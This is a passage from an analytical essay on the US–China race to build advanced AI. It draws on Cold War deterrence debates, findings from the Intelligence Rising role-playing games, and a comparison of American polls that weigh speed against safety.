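They therefore disagreed about more than whether a tyranny could be worse than extinction. Suppose that standing firm meant a 2% chance of annihilation and a 5% chance of communist rule, while disarming unilaterally meant no chance of annihilation but a 60% chance of communist rule. Standing firm would then be better for anyone whose v was below about 0.96. If standing firm meant a 20% chance of annihilation instead, the limit would fall to about 0.64. Two people with a v of 0.8 could therefore take opposite sides because they disagreed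 about how well deterrence worked.

Russell's own change of mind fits this. In the late 1940s, when only America had the bomb, he suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of nuclear weapons. By 1958 a war could destroy both sides, and although he still disliked communism, he thought the risk had become too high.

Hook's practical argument fits AI poorly. Willingness to fight can lower the chance of war because an enemy sees it and backs down. But being willing to lose control of a superintelligence doesn't make that loss less likely, and it may lead to decisions that make it more likely. It could help only if it persuaded the rival to give up the race, and the rival might just as easily speed up.

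The Cold War ended without annihilation or a communist victory, as Hook had hoped. That is some evidence for his view of deterrence, but it is weaker than it seems, because the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war several times, and nobody would be here to discuss the outcome if they had fought one.

### Playing out the race

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about the development of advanced AI. Three of the paper's four authors ran the games between September 2020 and July 2024.

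A typical game had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two playing the American and Chinese governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn represented about two years. Every turn, each team chose two policies and divided up its research effort, and it could keep either choice secret. A team that deployed the most advanced AI rolled a die to find out whether the system was safe. Several teams often reached this stage in the same turn, and a single unsafe system meant a bad outcome for every team.

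The players included students, academics and staff of AI companies, insurers and think tanks. Almost half of the 43 games took place in Britain and seven in the United States. At least 39 included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, so most groups knew more about the dangers than the public does.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no exact figure for how often players raced, but racing was clearly the norm. When research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. In most games the governments also competed through the companies, and in a large minority they competed directly. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it deploying its AI.

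No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Many players understood the danger and had spent earlier turns lecturing the other teams about it.

In a few games, the teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly. The facilitator could then ask each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity chose to cheat.

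The games that went well almost always involved cooperation. Cooperation worked best when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict inspections. Pausing before anyone reached the most advanced AI often prevented a disaster. Nearly every game had at least one team that pushed for safety, but one such team was not enough to make the game go well.

Running the games also made the facilitators more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially under an agreement that let Western states keep their independence. They thought losing on those terms was far better than a global catastrophe, so in the report's terms, they raised their v. They also came to see it as critical to promise that both democracies and autocracies would survive, because the teams that started wars were the ones that feared the end of their country.

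Players acting as the Chinese government took safety at least as seriously as those acting as the American government, and the companies were usually the most careless. This is weak evidence about China, because most players were from Europe or the United States and were guessing how Chinese officials would behave.

The results depend heavily on the people who ran the games. The facilitators designed the exercise partly to teach players about the dangers of AI, and they built it so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. They also decided the effects of most actions. They wrote standard notes after only 17 of the 43 games and relied on memory and occasional client reports for much of the rest.

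The players never delayed, which probably exaggerates how reckless real developers would be. A bad die roll causes no real harm, and a team that waits on the last turn has no later turn in which to benefit. Real companies have a future to protect, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some of their work. However, neither thought it was about to deploy a superintelligence, which is the decision the players faced.

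Governments hold exercises too, with players who might one day make these decisions, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that military universities and think tanks keep much of their wargaming knowledge to themselves. The best-documented games therefore mostly involve players with the least real power.

### What Americans choose in polls

Americans like the idea of leading in AI when survey questions mention no drawbacks. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 people surveyed rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10. The same share were equally concerned about China becoming the leader. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a Gallup survey in which 79% thought it important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries.

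Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of 3,488 adults called American leadership extremely or very important and another 34% called it somewhat important, for a total of 77%. The three surveys mostly agree, though Pew's seems to show much less enthusiasm if only the 43% are counted.

Answers change when people have to choose between speed and safety. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and TIME's report on a June 2024 poll all include questions that pose this choice. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) and *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describe questions that mention the possibility of America falling behind. America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, asked people to compare two dangers instead.

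| Source | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | American public, 2025 | Develop AI slowly and get it right, or quickly despite mistakes | 77% slowly, 23% quickly |
| Vigers and Lall | US adults | Keep safety and data rules even if AI develops more slowly, or go as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% keep rules, 9% go fast, 11% unsure |
| TIME | 1,040 people, June 2024 | Be careful, or try to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% of both parties' voters careful |
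| Fox News | 1,001 registered voters, December 2025 | Be careful to manage risks, or advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Swartz | 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China may take the lead | Majority for stricter rules |
| Goddard | Politico poll, September 2026 | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, to reduce the risk of AI destroying humanity | Split |
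| America's New Majority Project | Americans, undated | Which is the greater risk to American safety: China leading in AI, or rapid American development | More chose China leading |

Mentioning China seems to affect answers less than saying that America might lose. The Fox News question names China and the Axios question does not, yet their results are almost the same. The Fox question presents staying ahead as a benefit of speed but doesn't say that caution means falling behind. Support for caution appears weaker in the polls that do say so. However, these polls had different samples and dates, and "stricter rules" may sound milder than "slow down". To isolate the effect of the wording, a pollster would have to give different versions to random halves of the same sample.

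The Politico result is the hardest to interpret. In that poll, 63% said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but people were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind. Some of those against slowing may think a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as extinction, which implies a low v. Others may expect China to build the same dangerous AI anyway, so an American slowdown would do little to protect them. The poll question doesn't separate these two groups.

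CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,051 adults. Respondents favoured slowing AI down without stopping it, though most also said America must develop it faster than China. These wishes are compatible, since an agreement that slowed both countries would satisfy them, and so would an American slowdown that used up only part of the lead.

When people rate priorities separately, competing with China ranks fairly low. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Republicans cared more about competition than Democrats did. About half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about three-quarters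 of Democrats.

Many Americans also believe their country is already losing. In the Pew Research Center survey, 36% said China was more advanced in AI and 12% said America was, although most measurements put America ahead by several months. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reports that 15% were confident that America would have the most advanced AI in ten years. Many people who answer a question about giving up America's lead therefore don't think it has one. If they learned that America was ahead, some might want to protect the lead, while others might feel safe enough to slow down.

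Who pays for a poll also matters. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, commissioned the survey that TIME reported. That survey also found that 50% wanted America to use its advantage to restrict dangerous AI everywhere, while 23% preferred to outpace China. A coalition of artists' groups paid for the poll reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026). America's New Majority Project advises readers that the threat from China can soften support for restrictions. This is useful to campaigns, and it gives other readers a good reason to check a poll's question before its result.

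Chinese opinion is harder to compare. Stanford's 2025 AI Index reported an Ipsos survey in which 83% of people in China said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. The question did not mention a race or a catastrophe. Online surveys in China also reach mostly educated people in cities, and some may be reluctant to criticise something their government promotes.

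To measure v, a pollster would have to ask Americans how high a risk of human extinction they would accept from an American victory before they preferred a Chinese victory in which China kept control of its AI. Asking Chinese people the same question with the countries swapped would show whether each public fears the other country's victory as much as its own leaders do.
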